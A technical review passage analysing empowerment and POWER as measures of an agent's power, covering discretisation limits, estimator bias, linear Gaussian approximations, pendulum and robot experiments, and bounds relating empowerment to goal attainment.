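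For POWER with independent uniform rewards, the limit depends on whether the grid is refined or the noise is removed first. Suppose the agent ends at a random point in a small square around its target. On a very fine grid, that square contains a huge number of cells, so their average reward is close to 1/2 wherever the agent aims. With a 1-metre square and 1-centimetre cells, even the best target in either region has an expected reward of at most about 0.51. Refining the grid first therefore gives 1/2 from every state, however little noise there is, while removing the noise first gives 1.

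Average graded reachability has the same problem when the travel discount $\gamma_r$ is below 1. With any random disturbance that has a density, the score goes to zero as the grid gets finer, and this limit stays zero if the disturbance then shrinks. Without noise, an agent that can reach any point of its region in one step scores $\gamma_r$ times the region's share of the whole space. In the 20 by 20 metre hall, that share is 1% for an agent at B and 0.25% for an agent at A.

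A physical agent is subject to real noise, while the grid is only part of the calculation, so the appropriate order of limits is to keep the noise fixed and make the cells much smaller than it. A noiseless simulation on a grid takes the limits in the opposite order, removing the noise before refining the grid, even if the modeller intends it to approximate a machine with very little noise.

The table lists the limits for reachable regions in $d$ dimensions, where $N$ is the number of reachable cells. Its entries apply when the two states being compared have reachable regions of different volumes or, for scores whose limit depends on the state, different limits.

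| Score | Assumptions | Limit as $h\to0$ | Does the ranking settle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell count | same dimension, boundary without volume | infinite; ratios approach volume ratios | yes, by volume |
| Cell count | different dimensions | infinite; the ratio also diverges | yes, by dimension |
| Average graded reachability | disturbance with a density, $\gamma_r<1$ | 0; ratios converge | yes, but the order depends on the disturbance |
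| Empowerment | fixed noise, limited actions | the true capacity | yes, but the order depends on the noise |
| Empowerment | no noise, continuous control | infinite, like $\log_2 N$ | yes, by volume |
| Empowerment | no noise, finitely many action sequences with distinct outcomes | logarithm of their number | no, it becomes a tie |
| POWER | independent uniform rewards, free choice of cell | 1 | yes, by volume, but the gap vanishes |
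| Average value of final cell | independent Gaussian rewards of variance 1, free choice of cell | infinite, like $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ | yes, by volume, but the gap vanishes |
| Average value of final cell | Gaussian rewards of variance $1/b$ with uniform $b$, free choice of cell | infinite, like $h^{-d/2}\sqrt{2\ln N}$ | yes, by volume, and the gap grows |
| Average optimal value | fixed prior with finite average slope, $\gamma\kappa<1$ | the true average value, with an error of order $h$ | yes, but the order depends on the prior |

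## Do finite grids and Gaussian approximations keep the ranking?

Convergence results assume that the cells keep shrinking and the probabilities are known. In practice, a modeller has cells of a fixed size and a limited number of simulated runs, and often replaces the true channel with one that is easier to solve. Each of these can change which of two states ranks higher.

### Cell edges and bins

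In the rounding example from Salge and colleagues, an agent that moves 0.2 to the left or right along a line has 1 bit of empowerment at position 1.5 and 0 bits at position 1.0, only because of where the cell edges lie. Shifting the edges by half a cell swaps the two scores. The error disappears once the cells are no wider than 0.4, the distance between the two outcomes, because no cell can contain both.

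If the agent can move any distance up to 0.2, smaller cells reduce the error but never eliminate it. With cells 0.1 wide, the agent can reach four or five cells, depending on where it starts, which gives 2 or 2.32 bits. With cells 0.01 wide, the result is 5.32 or 5.36 bits.

Uniform binning uses cells of equal width, many of which may stay empty while a few hold most of the data. Maximum-entropy binning instead adjusts the widths until every bin holds about the same number of observed outcomes. The modeller must then use the same bins for all the states being compared. If there were no noise and each state had four bins fitted to its own outcomes, an agent confined to a millimetre and one free to roam a kilometre would both score 2 bits.

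Salge and colleagues therefore advise choosing one set of bins for all states. These bins are narrowest in the places the agent visited most while the data were being collected, so a metre there spans more bins and counts for more.

### Too few samples

The simplest way to estimate mutual information is to count how often each action led to each cell and treat these frequencies as the true probabilities. This estimate is usually too high. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) explains that in experiments on neurons with few trials, chance differences between the responses make the stimuli look easier to tell apart than they are. Two actions with identical effects can look different for the same reason.

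*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) gives the size of this error for large samples. With $r$ actions, $s$ cells and $n$ samples in total, the estimate is too high by about

$$\frac{(r-1)(s-1)}{2n}$$

nats on average, where a nat is 1.44 bits.

Suppose an agent has ten actions that have no effect, while random disturbances scatter it evenly over 100 cells, so its true empowerment is 0. The table shows the average estimate if the modeller samples each action equally often.

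| Samples per action | Average estimate (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 2.59 |
| 1 | 3.23 |

The last figure is close to $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits, the maximum for ten actions. With so few samples, almost every outcome falls in its own cell. Salge and colleagues warn that every state can then reach the maximum, which makes the score meaningless.

The ranking can fail well before that point. An agent with a reliable choice between two outcomes scores 1 bit however few samples there are. With ten samples per action, the helpless agent outranks it. Subtracting the expected error doesn't help, because the formula puts that error at 6.4 bits, which is more than the estimate.

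*On the Theory and Algorithm for rigorous discretization* (2014) observes that estimates generally rise with the number of bins, which would be harmless if the ranking stayed the same. But the error raises estimates more in noisy states than in calm ones, because disturbances in noisy states scatter the outcomes over more cells.

### Sampling from densities

Jung and colleagues avoid cells in the state space by working with probability densities. They use the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, a standard way to find a channel's capacity, which starts by giving every action sequence the same probability. Let $p_\nu$ be the current probability of sequence $a_\nu$ and $p(x'|a_\nu)$ the density of its outcome. In each round, the algorithm calculates how distinctive the outcomes of each sequence are:

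$$d_\nu=\int p(x'|a_\nu)\log\frac{p(x'|a_\nu)}{\sum_i p_i\,p(x'|a_i)}\,dx'.$$

It then multiplies each $p_\nu$ by $e^{d_\nu}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This shifts probability from redundant sequences to those with distinctive outcomes. The probability-weighted average of the $d_\nu$ approaches the capacity.

This reweighting matters when many actions are redundant. Suppose 99 of 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another. If all actions are equally likely, the outcome carries only 0.08 bits of information about the action. The algorithm raises the probability of the last action to one half, which gives the correct value of 1 bit.

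The integral is hard to compute in several dimensions, so Jung and colleagues draw 200 random outcomes for each sequence and average the logarithm over them. This requires a formula for the density, and they assume Gaussian noise that is independent in each coordinate. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of sequences. The pendulum has 125 sequences, so each state requires about 3 million comparisons per round.

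The method was tested on three simulated machines. In each case, a controller looked one step ahead and chose the action that led to the state with the highest empowerment.

- The pendulum's motor is too weak to lift it directly. The controller swung it back and forth, brought it upright and kept it there. Its path was nearly the same as that of a controller optimised for this goal.
- The acrobot is a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint. It swung up into a handstand and balanced. Its two basic actions, full torque in either direction, can't hold a handstand, so Jung and colleagues added a third action, a balancing controller that works only near that position.
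- The bicycle stayed up for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting angles and leaning speeds. In many of the failures, nothing could have prevented the fall.

One of the bicycle's failures was due to the estimator. Starting upright but tipping at 20 degrees per second, the bicycle recovered when tipping to one side and fell when tipping to the other. With more random samples, it recovered in both cases. Sampling error had changed the ranking of actions near the limit of what the bicycle can recover from.

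These successes are limited evidence about the ranking of states in general, because a controller that looks one step ahead needs only the correct order of a few neighbouring states.

In another pendulum experiment, the agent also had to learn the dynamics. Using a statistical model that assumes smooth motion, it reached its final performance after 3 episodes. RMAX, a standard learning algorithm that was given the goal but had to explore a grid, took 23 episodes at a grid size of 25 and 165 at a grid size of 100, though its final performance was better.

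### The linear Gaussian shortcut

In *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012) replaced the sampled channel with the linear Gaussian channel, whose capacity water-filling can compute. For horizons of more than two steps, calculating scores for all the pendulum's states took days with the sampling methods and less than a second with the new one.

This shortcut can reverse a ranking even without gravity or walls. Suppose the sensor in the running example has an error spread evenly over two thirds of a metre in each direction. With hard limits on where the agent can go, the strip has a capacity of 4.15 bits and the square 4.00. The Gaussian formula, with noise of the same standard deviation and $P=1$, gives 5.70 bits for the strip's gains and 5.78 for the square's. The rankings differ because the two states tie at a different noise level under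 the Gaussian formula than under hard limits.

**The pendulum's matrix.** Salge and colleagues assumed that the pendulum's speed and acceleration are constant within each time step of length $\Delta t$. For three steps, this gives the matrix

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}2\Delta t&\Delta t&0\\1+k\cos\theta&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad k=\frac{g\,\Delta t^2}{l},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $l$ is the pendulum's length and $\theta$ is the angle from upright that it would reach after two steps without control. Each column gives the effect of one push on the final angle and the final angular speed. With fewer than three steps, the matrix would be the same in every state. Most of their maps use a similar matrix for four steps.

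When the motor was weak, all the methods gave the hanging position a low score and the upright position a high one, and they agreed on a path of high scores leading to the top. But the linear maps shown next to the sampled ones used three combinations of power and time step, from $P=0.1$ with 0.5-second steps to $P=0.9$ with 1.3-second steps, while the sampled maps used 0.2-second steps. Salge and colleagues found the resemblance for particular choices of these parameters and judged it by eye, so their comparison doesn't show how often the methods rank two states in the same order.

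They also computed one-step maps with 36 bins for the angle and different numbers of bins for the angular speed. When they ignored the speed, the map was a simple wave that depended only on the angle. Two speed bins added some structure, and 20 gave a map similar to the sampling method's. They concluded that binning needs many bins to be accurate, although it may be the better method if the agent's real sensors round their readings.

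Without equations, one can fit the matrix to simulated runs. Salge and colleagues used 625 runs per state, with $P=0.1$ and steps of 0.7 seconds. Runs that covered every combination of five evenly spaced pushes gave almost the same map as the equations, but the same number of runs with random pushes gave a very noisy one. A controller that used the noisy map left the hanging position but usually failed to balance at the top.

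### Power and time step

Salge and colleagues varied $P$ and $\Delta t$ from 0.1 to 1.5 to see how these settings affect the behaviour of a simulated pendulum, which always started at the bottom. Every hundredth of a second, the controller calculated where each of several pushes would lead if it continued for half a second, and chose the one that led to the highest empowerment.

Some runs ended with the pendulum balanced upright, some with it swinging or spinning endlessly, and some with it still hanging. At every motor power tested, at least one time step led to the upright position. The time step is a setting of the calculation, not the simulated machine, so the failures came from the empowerment map rather than a weak motor.

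With short time steps, the score accounts only for the near future. In the worst case, the motor pushes the pendulum towards the top until gravity balances the push, and the pendulum stays there at an angle. In other runs, it overshoots the top and keeps spinning. Long time steps cover more of the future but make the linear approximation worse. At 1.5 seconds, the map shows fine ripples that lead the controller to choose poor actions.

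Comparing time steps at the same $P$ is also a problem because the printed matrix lacks a factor of $\Delta t$ that appears in its derivation from accelerations. The matrix is correct if each action is a sudden change in speed, but then the same $P$ allows accelerations 15 times as large with 0.1-second steps as with 1.5-second steps.

The time step may also explain why a ridge of high empowerment appears around the hanging position when the power is high. A frictionless pendulum preserves areas in the plane of angle and angular speed, but each step of the approximation multiplies those areas by $|1-k\cos\theta|$. For a pendulum 1 metre long and steps of 0.7 seconds, this factor is 5.8 near the hanging position and 3.8 near the upright one. The agent therefore seems to have more room for distinct outcomes than it does, especially near the hanging position.

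The table compares the approximation with the exact solution for small deviations from each position, assuming three pushes, noise with a variance of 1 and the capacity formula with squared gains.

| $P$ | Stepwise approximation (bits): upright, hanging | Exact linear solution (bits): upright, hanging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.64, 2.12 | 5.40, 0.65 |
| 10 | 4.43, 4.58 | 7.06, 2.02 |
| 100 | 7.33, 7.78 | 9.48, 4.67 |

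The hanging position overtakes the upright one at $P=6.3$ in the approximation, but the upright position ranks higher at every $P$ in the exact solution. With $\omega=\sqrt{g/l}$, a push near the top changes the angle a time $\tau$ later in proportion to $\sinh(\omega\tau)/\omega$ and the speed in proportion to $\cosh(\omega\tau)$. Near the bottom, $\sin$ and $\cos$ replace $\sinh$ and $\cosh$, and they are never larger in magnitude. Both the largest gain and the product of the two gains are therefore higher at the top, which is enough to make the capacity higher there at any power.

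The four-step matrix exaggerates the product of the gains at the bottom in the same way. So the ridge in the published maps may well come from the long time step, which would weaken the argument that a strong motor gives the agent less reason to balance the pendulum.

The exact linear solution predicts that a push of 1 radian per second near the top changes the angle by 12.8 radians after 1.4 seconds. That is about two full turns, too large a movement for a formula that describes only small deviations.

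### Walls, contacts and new options

Linearisation fails most clearly at walls. Suppose an agent can move up to 1 metre in either direction along a line, and its sensor has an error spread evenly over 0.1 metres. On open floor, the agent's capacity is $\log_2 21=4.39$ bits. In the middle of a gap 0.2 metres wide, it is $\log_2 3=1.58$ bits. But a very small action has the same effect in both places, so a matrix of derivatives gives both the same score. If the agent touches a wall, the derivative doesn't exist, because pushing towards the wall has no effect and pushing away from it does.

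C-STEP handles such gaps better because Daubt and Redder simulate whole paths and check them for collisions. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that collisions can make the linear method's error "uncontrollably large", and suggest splitting the motion into pieces and linearising each separately.

The same problem affects new options. Suppose a box stands half a metre from the agent. Small actions don't reach it, so the derivative of its position with respect to the actions is zero and the box adds nothing to the score, even if the agent could easily walk over and push it. Jung and colleagues' method can detect the box if one of the action sequences reaches it within the horizon. They note that none of their tasks contains anything that opens up new options in this way. The pendulum and bicycle tasks therefore can't show whether an approximation would find such an object.

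Fitting the matrix to larger actions recovers some of the lost information. In the narrow gap, most moves end at a wall. If the modeller samples moves evenly between −1 and 1 metre, the best-fitting line there has a slope of 0.15 instead of 1. With $P$ equal to the mean square of those moves, the linear formula gives 1.66 bits in the gap and 4.32 on open floor, close to the true values. The error in this example came from taking the derivative at zero. A linear model fitted to the whole range of actions still ranks the two places correctly.

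### Learning the channel from data

Zhao and colleagues train a neural network to predict such a matrix for each state from recorded runs. A second network learns to act, with empowerment as its reward. For camera images, encoder networks first compress the observations and action sequences into shorter vectors, and the matrix links these vectors.

This method was the only one of three that consistently brought the pendulum upright. The other two train neural networks to estimate a lower bound on the mutual information. The maps that Zhao and colleagues learned also resemble the one they treat as the ground truth. But that map comes from Salge and colleagues' three-step matrix, so the comparison tests whether the network reproduces the linear approximation, not whether it reproduces the true capacity.

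Their test with walls is more informative about the ranking. A ball in a square room had to get past a thick wall through either a narrow central tunnel or a wider tunnel further from the goal. The ball could move at most 0.5 units per step in each direction, and empowerment was calculated over five steps. Empowerment was lower in the corners and inside the tunnels, as it should be. When empowerment was given more weight, the agent was more likely to take the longer, safer route.

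The learned vectors make the noise level hard to interpret. The capacity formula assumes noise with a variance of 1 in the vectors' units, but accurate reconstruction doesn't fix their scale, because an encoder could make all its outputs ten times as large and the decoder could undo this. Training therefore helps to determine how much noise the agent effectively has. For the simple systems without images, Zhao and colleagues use the original coordinates, so the noise is in radians or metres.

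### Short time steps and Lyapunov exponents

Tiomkin and colleagues avoid the distortion that long time steps cause by reducing the step to a thousandth of a second, while looking half a second ahead. They show that the pendulum's score approaches a limit as the step shrinks, both in the two rest positions and when the pendulum passes the bottom at 5 radians per second. The limit is above zero only if the power constraint caps the integral of squared torque over time. If it capped the sum of squared torques over the steps, shortening the steps would drive the score to zero.

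They also relate empowerment to Lyapunov exponents, which describe how fast nearly identical states of a system drift apart. If a small difference grows like $e^{\lambda t}$, the exponent is $\lambda$. Their control Lyapunov exponents consider only differences that an action can cause. Let $J_s$ be the matrix of derivatives of the state after $s$ steps with respect to an initial action. The exponents are the logarithms of the eigenvalues of

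$$\Lambda=\lim_{s\to\infty}\left(J_sJ_s^\top\right)^{1/s}.$$

This link helps explain when noise affects the ranking. Suppose one direction dominates and its gain grows like $e^{\lambda t}$. With noise of variance 1, the capacity over a long horizon $t$ is approximately

$$\frac{\lambda t}{\ln 2}+\frac12\log_2 P.$$

Changing the power or the noise then adds the same amount to every such state's score, and the ranking depends on $\lambda$. For a 1-metre pendulum, $\lambda$ is zero at the bottom and 3.13 per second at the top, where each additional second of horizon adds 4.5 bits. But over a long horizon the deviations outgrow the range in which the linear formula is valid, so this argument doesn't show that a real machine's ranking is independent of noise.

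Tiomkin and colleagues limited the motor to 1 newton-metre, about a tenth of what it would need to hold the pendulum horizontally. Maximising empowerment brought the pendulum to the top after about 13 seconds. Maximising either of two related scores, one based on the control Lyapunov exponents and one on how a single action affects the whole later path, took about 10 seconds. Empowerment also balanced a double pendulum and a pole on a cart. The three scores had similar maps for the single pendulum, which suggests that the ranking there doesn't depend much on which actions and later states the score includes.

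### Letting the planned actions change the channel

All these linear estimates except the fitted ones describe small variations around doing nothing. Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, instead consider variations around a planned sequence of actions $\bar u$, and they choose the plan that gives the highest score:

$$\mathcal{E}(x_0)=\max_{\bar u,\,\Sigma_u}\ \tfrac12\ln\det\left(F(x_0,\bar u)\,\Sigma_u\,F(x_0,\bar u)^\top+\Sigma_\epsilon\right).$$

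Here $F$ contains the effects of small changes to the plan, $\Sigma_u$ is the covariance of those changes, and $\Sigma_\epsilon$ is the covariance of the noise. In a linear system $F$ doesn't depend on the plan, so the new score ranks states as before. But for a hanging pendulum, a plan that swings it towards the top can increase the gains. The score of the hanging position then includes control the agent would acquire on the way up. Similarly, if the plan had the agent walk to the box, the box's position would count towards the score.

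This changes what the score measures. Two states that rank differently around zero action may score almost the same if good plans from both eventually lead to the same place.

Chung and colleagues tested the score with four standard methods for searching over plans. On the cart-pole, the pole spent between 22% and 81% of the time near upright, depending on the search method. On the double pendulum, no method exceeded 3%. A task reward given only near the upright position failed on its own, but combining it with empowerment raised the cart-pole results to between 60% and 100%. A failed run doesn't show that the score ranked the states badly, because the search may have missed a good plan.

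They also dropped a simulated one-legged hopper from a height. It recovered from the fall and settled into a crouch, which scored as more controllable than standing straight. Zhao and colleagues describe their hopper's final posture as standing, although they used a different estimator and looked 64 steps ahead.

The studies set their parameters in very different ways, and few tested how much these settings matter.

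| Study | Noise | Power or actions | Horizon | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | variance 0.01 or 0.001 | 3 or 5 possible actions | 3 or 5 actions | settings found by trial and error |
| Salge and colleagues, pendulum study | variance 1 | $P$ from 0.1 to 5 | mostly 4 steps of 0.1 to 1.5 s | tested for $P$ and time step |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gaussian, variance 1 in the formula | no value given for $P$ | 5 steps (tunnels), 64 (hopper) | not tested |
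| Tiomkin and colleagues | standard Gaussian | torque up to 1 newton-metre for the pendulum | 0.5 s for the pendulum | tested for time step only |
| Chung and colleagues | "small", no value given | no value given for $P$ | no value given | strong effect of horizon reported |

Chung and colleagues found that a longer horizon doesn't always improve the results, and they consider the choice of horizon an open problem for empowerment in general. In the linear formula, raising $P$ from 0.1 to 5, as Salge and colleagues did, has the same effect as dividing the noise's standard deviation by about seven. None of the other four studies compares its ranking of states across different levels of noise or power.

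## Do more distinguishable futures mean more ability to achieve goals?

An empowerment score, even an exact one, is a useful measure of power only if agents with higher scores can achieve more. Salge and colleagues hypothesise that maximising empowerment produces behaviour that helps with a wide range of goals. They compare empowerment to owning a corkscrew. Most people would rather have one, even if they have no bottle to open today and have never compared their possible lives with and without it. But Salge and colleagues note that an agent that maximises empowerment won't seek out a goal state that has low empowerment. The hypothesis is therefore mainly about how well placed an agent is before it learns its goal.

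### A guarantee for finite state spaces

Ji and colleagues prove one version of the hypothesis. Their agent has a set of skills (ways of behaving). Skill $z$ leads to the future state $s$ with probability $p(s|z)$, and $p(s)$ is the average of these probabilities over the skills. The agent then learns its reward function, which comes from their prior of independent Gaussian rewards with variance $1/b(s)$, and picks the skill that suits it best. Let $J$ be the agent's expected reward, averaged over the prior. Then

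$$J\ \ge\ \frac{I}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}\ \approx\ 0.50\,I,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between skill and future state in nats, and $c\approx0.80$ is the largest value of $\ln(1+x)/\sqrt x$. If the agent has the skills that achieve the state's empowerment, each bit of empowerment guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.34. Any fixed skill has an average reward of zero under this prior, so $J$ comes entirely from being able to choose.

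The proof first compares a skill $z$ with a skill picked at random. The agent can always do at least as well as the better of the two. When two quantities both average zero, the expected value of the larger one is half their expected absolute difference. Here the difference is Gaussian with variance

$$D_z=\sum_s\frac{\left(p(s|z)-p(s)\right)^2}{b(s)},$$

which gives $J\ge\sqrt{D_z/2\pi}$ for every skill, and so also $J\ge\sqrt{\bar D/2\pi}$, where $\bar D$ is the average of $D_z$ over the skills.

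The second step is to show that $I\le c\sqrt{\bar D}$. For each future state $s$, let $\chi^2(s)$ be the average over skills of $(p(s|z)/p(s)-1)^2$. By a standard inequality, an observer who sees state $s$ learns at most $\ln(1+\chi^2(s))$ nats about the skill, which is at most $c\sqrt{\chi^2(s)}$. Averaging this bound over the future states and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives $I\le c\sqrt{\bar D}$.

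The guarantee can be far below the true value. In the table, $b$ is uniform over the targets.

| Skills | Information (bits) | Guaranteed $J$ | Actual $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 targets, always reached | 1 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 4 targets, always reached | 2 | 0.69 | 2.06 |
| 100 targets, always reached | 6.64 | 2.28 | 25.1 |
| 4 targets, each reached 32.5% of the time by its own skill and 22.5% by each other skill | 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.21 |

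Ji and colleagues found the same pattern in small simulated environments, where the bound was tightest for agents with strong control over a few targets. The bound is loose when control is weak because information shrinks with the square of the agent's influence, while the reward shrinks only linearly.

### A guarantee is not a ranking

A state with less empowerment can therefore still be the better place to wait for a goal. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with two starting states. From the first, two skills lead with certainty to two different targets. From the second, three skills each reach their own target with probability 23/30 and each of the other two targets with probability 7/60. Empowerment is 1 bit in the first state and about 0.57 bits in the second, but $J$, a Gaussian width, is about 0.80 in the first and 0.95 in the second.

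However, these two widths come from different priors. The reference distribution $b$ is uniform over two targets for the first state and three for the second, so the rewards have variances of 2 and 3, respectively. If both states belong to one model and all rewards have a variance of 1, the widths are 0.564 and 0.550, and the first state ranks higher on both measures.

A small change repairs the example. With equal variances, the second state has the larger width if each skill reaches its own target more than 7/9 (about 78%) of the time, and it has less information if each skill does so less than about 90% of the time. At 80%, the first state has a width of 0.564 and 1 bit of information, while the second has a width of 0.592 and 0.66 bits. So the two measures can disagree even in a tiny finite model with a prior that treats all targets alike.

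### Unlimited bits in a small ball

In a continuous state space, the disagreement can be arbitrarily large. Ji and colleagues return to their $K$ skills that each lead straight to a separate target state, which gives $\gamma\log_2K$ bits. This calculation doesn't depend on where the targets are, so they can all lie in a ball of any radius $\varepsilon > 0$.

Suppose the reward $r$ changes by at most one unit per unit of distance. Let $s_z$ and $s_{z'}$ be the targets of two skills, and let $\bar s$ be the centre of the ball. The agent is at its target with probability $\gamma$, and otherwise at the shared starting state, so the skills' expected rewards differ by

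$$\gamma\,|r(s_z)-r(s_{z'})|\ \le\ \gamma\left(d(s_z,\bar s)+d(\bar s,s_{z'})\right)\ \le\ 2\gamma\varepsilon\ \le\ 2\varepsilon.$$

This bound stays the same as $K$ grows, and also when a continuum of skills makes the information infinite.

For example, let $\gamma=0.9$ and measure distance in metres. An agent with 1,024 targets within a millimetre of one point has 9 bits, but its choice of skill can change its reward by at most 0.0018. An agent with two targets 10 metres apart has only 0.9 bits, but its choice can change its reward by 9.

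The result depends on the limit on the slope. A pen nib that can move only within a single centimetre can still write any word, and the choice of word may matter a great deal. A goal about the text is not a smooth function of the nib's position, so the result doesn't apply to it.

The guarantee breaks because it assumes that neighbouring states have unrelated rewards, and in a continuous space that assumption fails. The rest of the proof carries over, since both steps work with integrals in place of sums, provided that noise gives the outcomes suitable densities. Suppose an agent can choose between two points, which counts as 1 bit if the agent always reaches the one it picks, and each point's reward has a variance of 1. With independent rewards, the choice adds 0.56 to the agent's reward on average. With smooth random rewards that vary over a length scale of 1 metre, it still adds 0.56 if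 the points are 10 metres apart, but only 0.004 if they are a centimetre apart.

Ji and colleagues also show that under other Gaussian priors, the guarantee shrinks to $\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$ times its original value, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance of the (rescaled) rewards along any pattern across the states. If rewards are smooth, their variance along the pattern that alternates between neighbouring cells goes to zero as the grid gets finer.

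The factor can be zero even on a coarse grid. For any $K$, Ji and colleagues construct a prior with a fixed total variance under which the $K$ skills carry $\gamma\log_2K$ bits but $J=0$. This prior puts all the variance along a pattern of rewards that the choice of skill can't affect. For instance, the reward might be the same at every target and differ only between goals, so the agent's choice of target could convey a lot of information without helping it achieve any goal.

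Something similar happens in practice. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) reports that two earlier methods that maximise mutual information taught a simulated four-legged robot only to hold different poses, unless researchers chose the features by hand. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a similar robot with empowerment measured over all 42 of its environment's variables. With the standard conditional form of mutual information, it learned tiny movements that scored highly but achieved nothing. With a different form of the objective, it moved to the middle of its arena, where it had the most room.

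The researchers had more success when they measured empowerment over selected variables. When they measured only control over a ball's position, the robot went to the ball and kicked it in different directions. In Crafter, a survival game, they measured only control over the agent's inventory, because an agent rewarded for control over its own health might learn to lower it. The agent unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method without external rewards. This supports the hypothesis, but the choice of variables already reflects a judgement about which kinds of control are useful.

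### Does realistic noise solve the problem?

Infinite information requires exact control, so a natural reply is that real noise removes the problem. Suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ affects each of $d$ directions, and the agent can aim only at points in the ball. No aim is further than $\varepsilon$ from the centre, so the mean square distance is at most $\varepsilon^2$. This acts as a power constraint of $\varepsilon^2$, and the Gaussian channel formula gives

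$$C\ \le\ \frac d2\log_2\left(1+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{d\,\sigma^2}\right).$$

Dytso, Al and colleagues (2018) write in *On the Capacity of the Peak Power Constrained Vector Gaussian Channel* that the exact capacity is an open problem in general, but they solve it for small balls, where the agent conveys the most information by aiming only at the surface. This holds for every radius up to $\sqrt d\,\sigma$ and somewhat beyond.

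For a disc with a radius of 1 millimetre, the bound is 0.007 bits if the noise is 1 centimetre and 0.58 bits if it is 1 millimetre. An agent with this much noise gets almost no credit for the disc. But if the noise is 1 micrometre, the bound is 18.9 bits, and the actual capacity is about 17.5 bits by the small-noise approximation. The difference in reward between any two aims is still at most 0.002.

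So noise makes the score finite, but it removes the disagreement only if it hides the differences that no goal depends on. The strip and the square show what happens when the scale of the noise differs from the scale of the goals. Empowerment is calculated for a sensor whose error is spread evenly over the stated width, and the goals are the earlier patchwork rewards, with patches of the stated size.

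| | Goals vary over 1 m | Goals vary over 0.1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Error of 1 m | both rank A higher | empowerment ranks A higher, goals rank B higher |
| Error of 0.1 m | empowerment ranks B higher, goals rank A higher | both rank B higher |

If the patches are as wide as the error, the number of distinguishable outcomes is close to the number of patches in reach, so the rankings nearly always agree. Empowerment counts differences that don't matter if the noise is finer than the goals, and it misses differences that do matter if the sensor is coarser than the goals. Missing them is less of a problem when the noise disturbs the outcome itself, because the agent then can't exploit such fine differences.

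For one family of goals, the scales match automatically. In a one-step setting where every outcome is a goal, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, prove that a fully rational person's individual power is at least their empowerment when the exponent $\zeta$ is 1. The same argument works for densities. If $p(y|a)$ is the density of outcome $y$ after action $a$, then

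$$C\ \le\ \log_2\int\max_a p(y|a)\,dy.$$

The inequality holds because replacing $p(y|a)$ inside the logarithm of the mutual information with its largest value over all actions can only increase the result. Jensen's inequality then gives the right-hand side. The integral is the average optimal value obtained earlier from Ollivier's goal-reaching prior. With a disturbance 1 metre wide, the logarithm of this integral is 3.60 bits for state A and 3.17 for B, while empowerment is 3.56 and 3.17. With a disturbance 0.1 metres wide, the logarithm and empowerment are equal in each state, at 7.66 bits for A and 8.78 for B.

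Empowerment is thus a good guide, at least in this example, if the goals are to hit particular points and extra precision is rewarded down to the limit set by the noise. A laboratory robot that places samples under a microscope may have such goals. A delivery robot doesn't have them if its customers only care which house it stops at, even if it can park to the nearest millimetre. Its designers could add artificial noise as wide as a driveway to the calculation, but they would then be choosing the noise to suit the goals.

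### Using distance instead of distinguishability

Another remedy is to change what the score measures. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) replaces the comparison of probabilities in mutual information with one based on distance. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) applies this measure to states and skills. In simplified notation, their dependence is

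$$I_W=\sup_f\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{actual}}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{independent}}[f]\right),$$

where $f$ assigns a number to each pair of a state and a skill, and changes by at most one unit per unit of distance. The first average is over the pairs that actually occur, and the second is over pairs that combine a random state with an independent random skill. Equivalently, $I_W$ is the least average distance that one must move probability to make the state independent of the skill.

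This score can't exceed $2\varepsilon$ when all outcomes lie in the small ball, however many skills the agent has, because no probability mass has to move further than the ball's diameter. Methods based on this score reward an agent for skills whose outcomes are far apart, so small changes of pose no longer bring much reward.

But the score needs a metric, and it depends on how far apart a region's states are rather than on the region's area. If only distances between states count and the agent controls its position exactly, the best skills lead to the corners of each region. The score is then about 5.0 metres for the strip and 1.7 metres for the square. It ranks the strip above the square at every resolution, as random linear goals do, even though the square has the advantage for goals that vary over a few centimetres. Measuring one coordinate in different units can also reverse the ranking.

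### From attaining goals to empowerment

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig connect empowerment with the probability of attaining each goal, rather than with how well an agent does on average. A person has one of $N$ equally likely goals. A robot affects what the person's actions do, but doesn't know which goal the person has. Goal revelation is the mutual information $I(G;\xi)$ between the goal $G$ and the trajectory $\xi$, the resulting sequence of states. It measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching the trajectory.

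If no trajectory satisfies two goals, an observer can guess that the person wanted whichever goal they attained. High individual power means that this guess is usually right. Fano's inequality, which relates the chance of a wrong guess to the remaining uncertainty, turns this into a minimum level of revelation:

$$B=\log_2N-h(e)-e\log_2(N-1),\qquad e=1-\frac{2^{I_h}}{N},$$

where $I_h$ is the person's individual power, $e$ is the largest possible error rate and $h(e)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $e$. (If $e$ exceeds the error rate of random guessing, $B$ is zero.) The goal can affect the trajectory only through the person's actions, which limits revelation from above. The full chain is

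$$B\ \le\ I(G;\xi)\ \le\ I(A\to\xi)\ \le\ \mathfrak{E},$$

where $I(A\to\xi)$ is directed information, the amount that the actions convey about later states, step by step. Empowerment $\mathfrak{E}$ is the largest value that any way of acting could give it.

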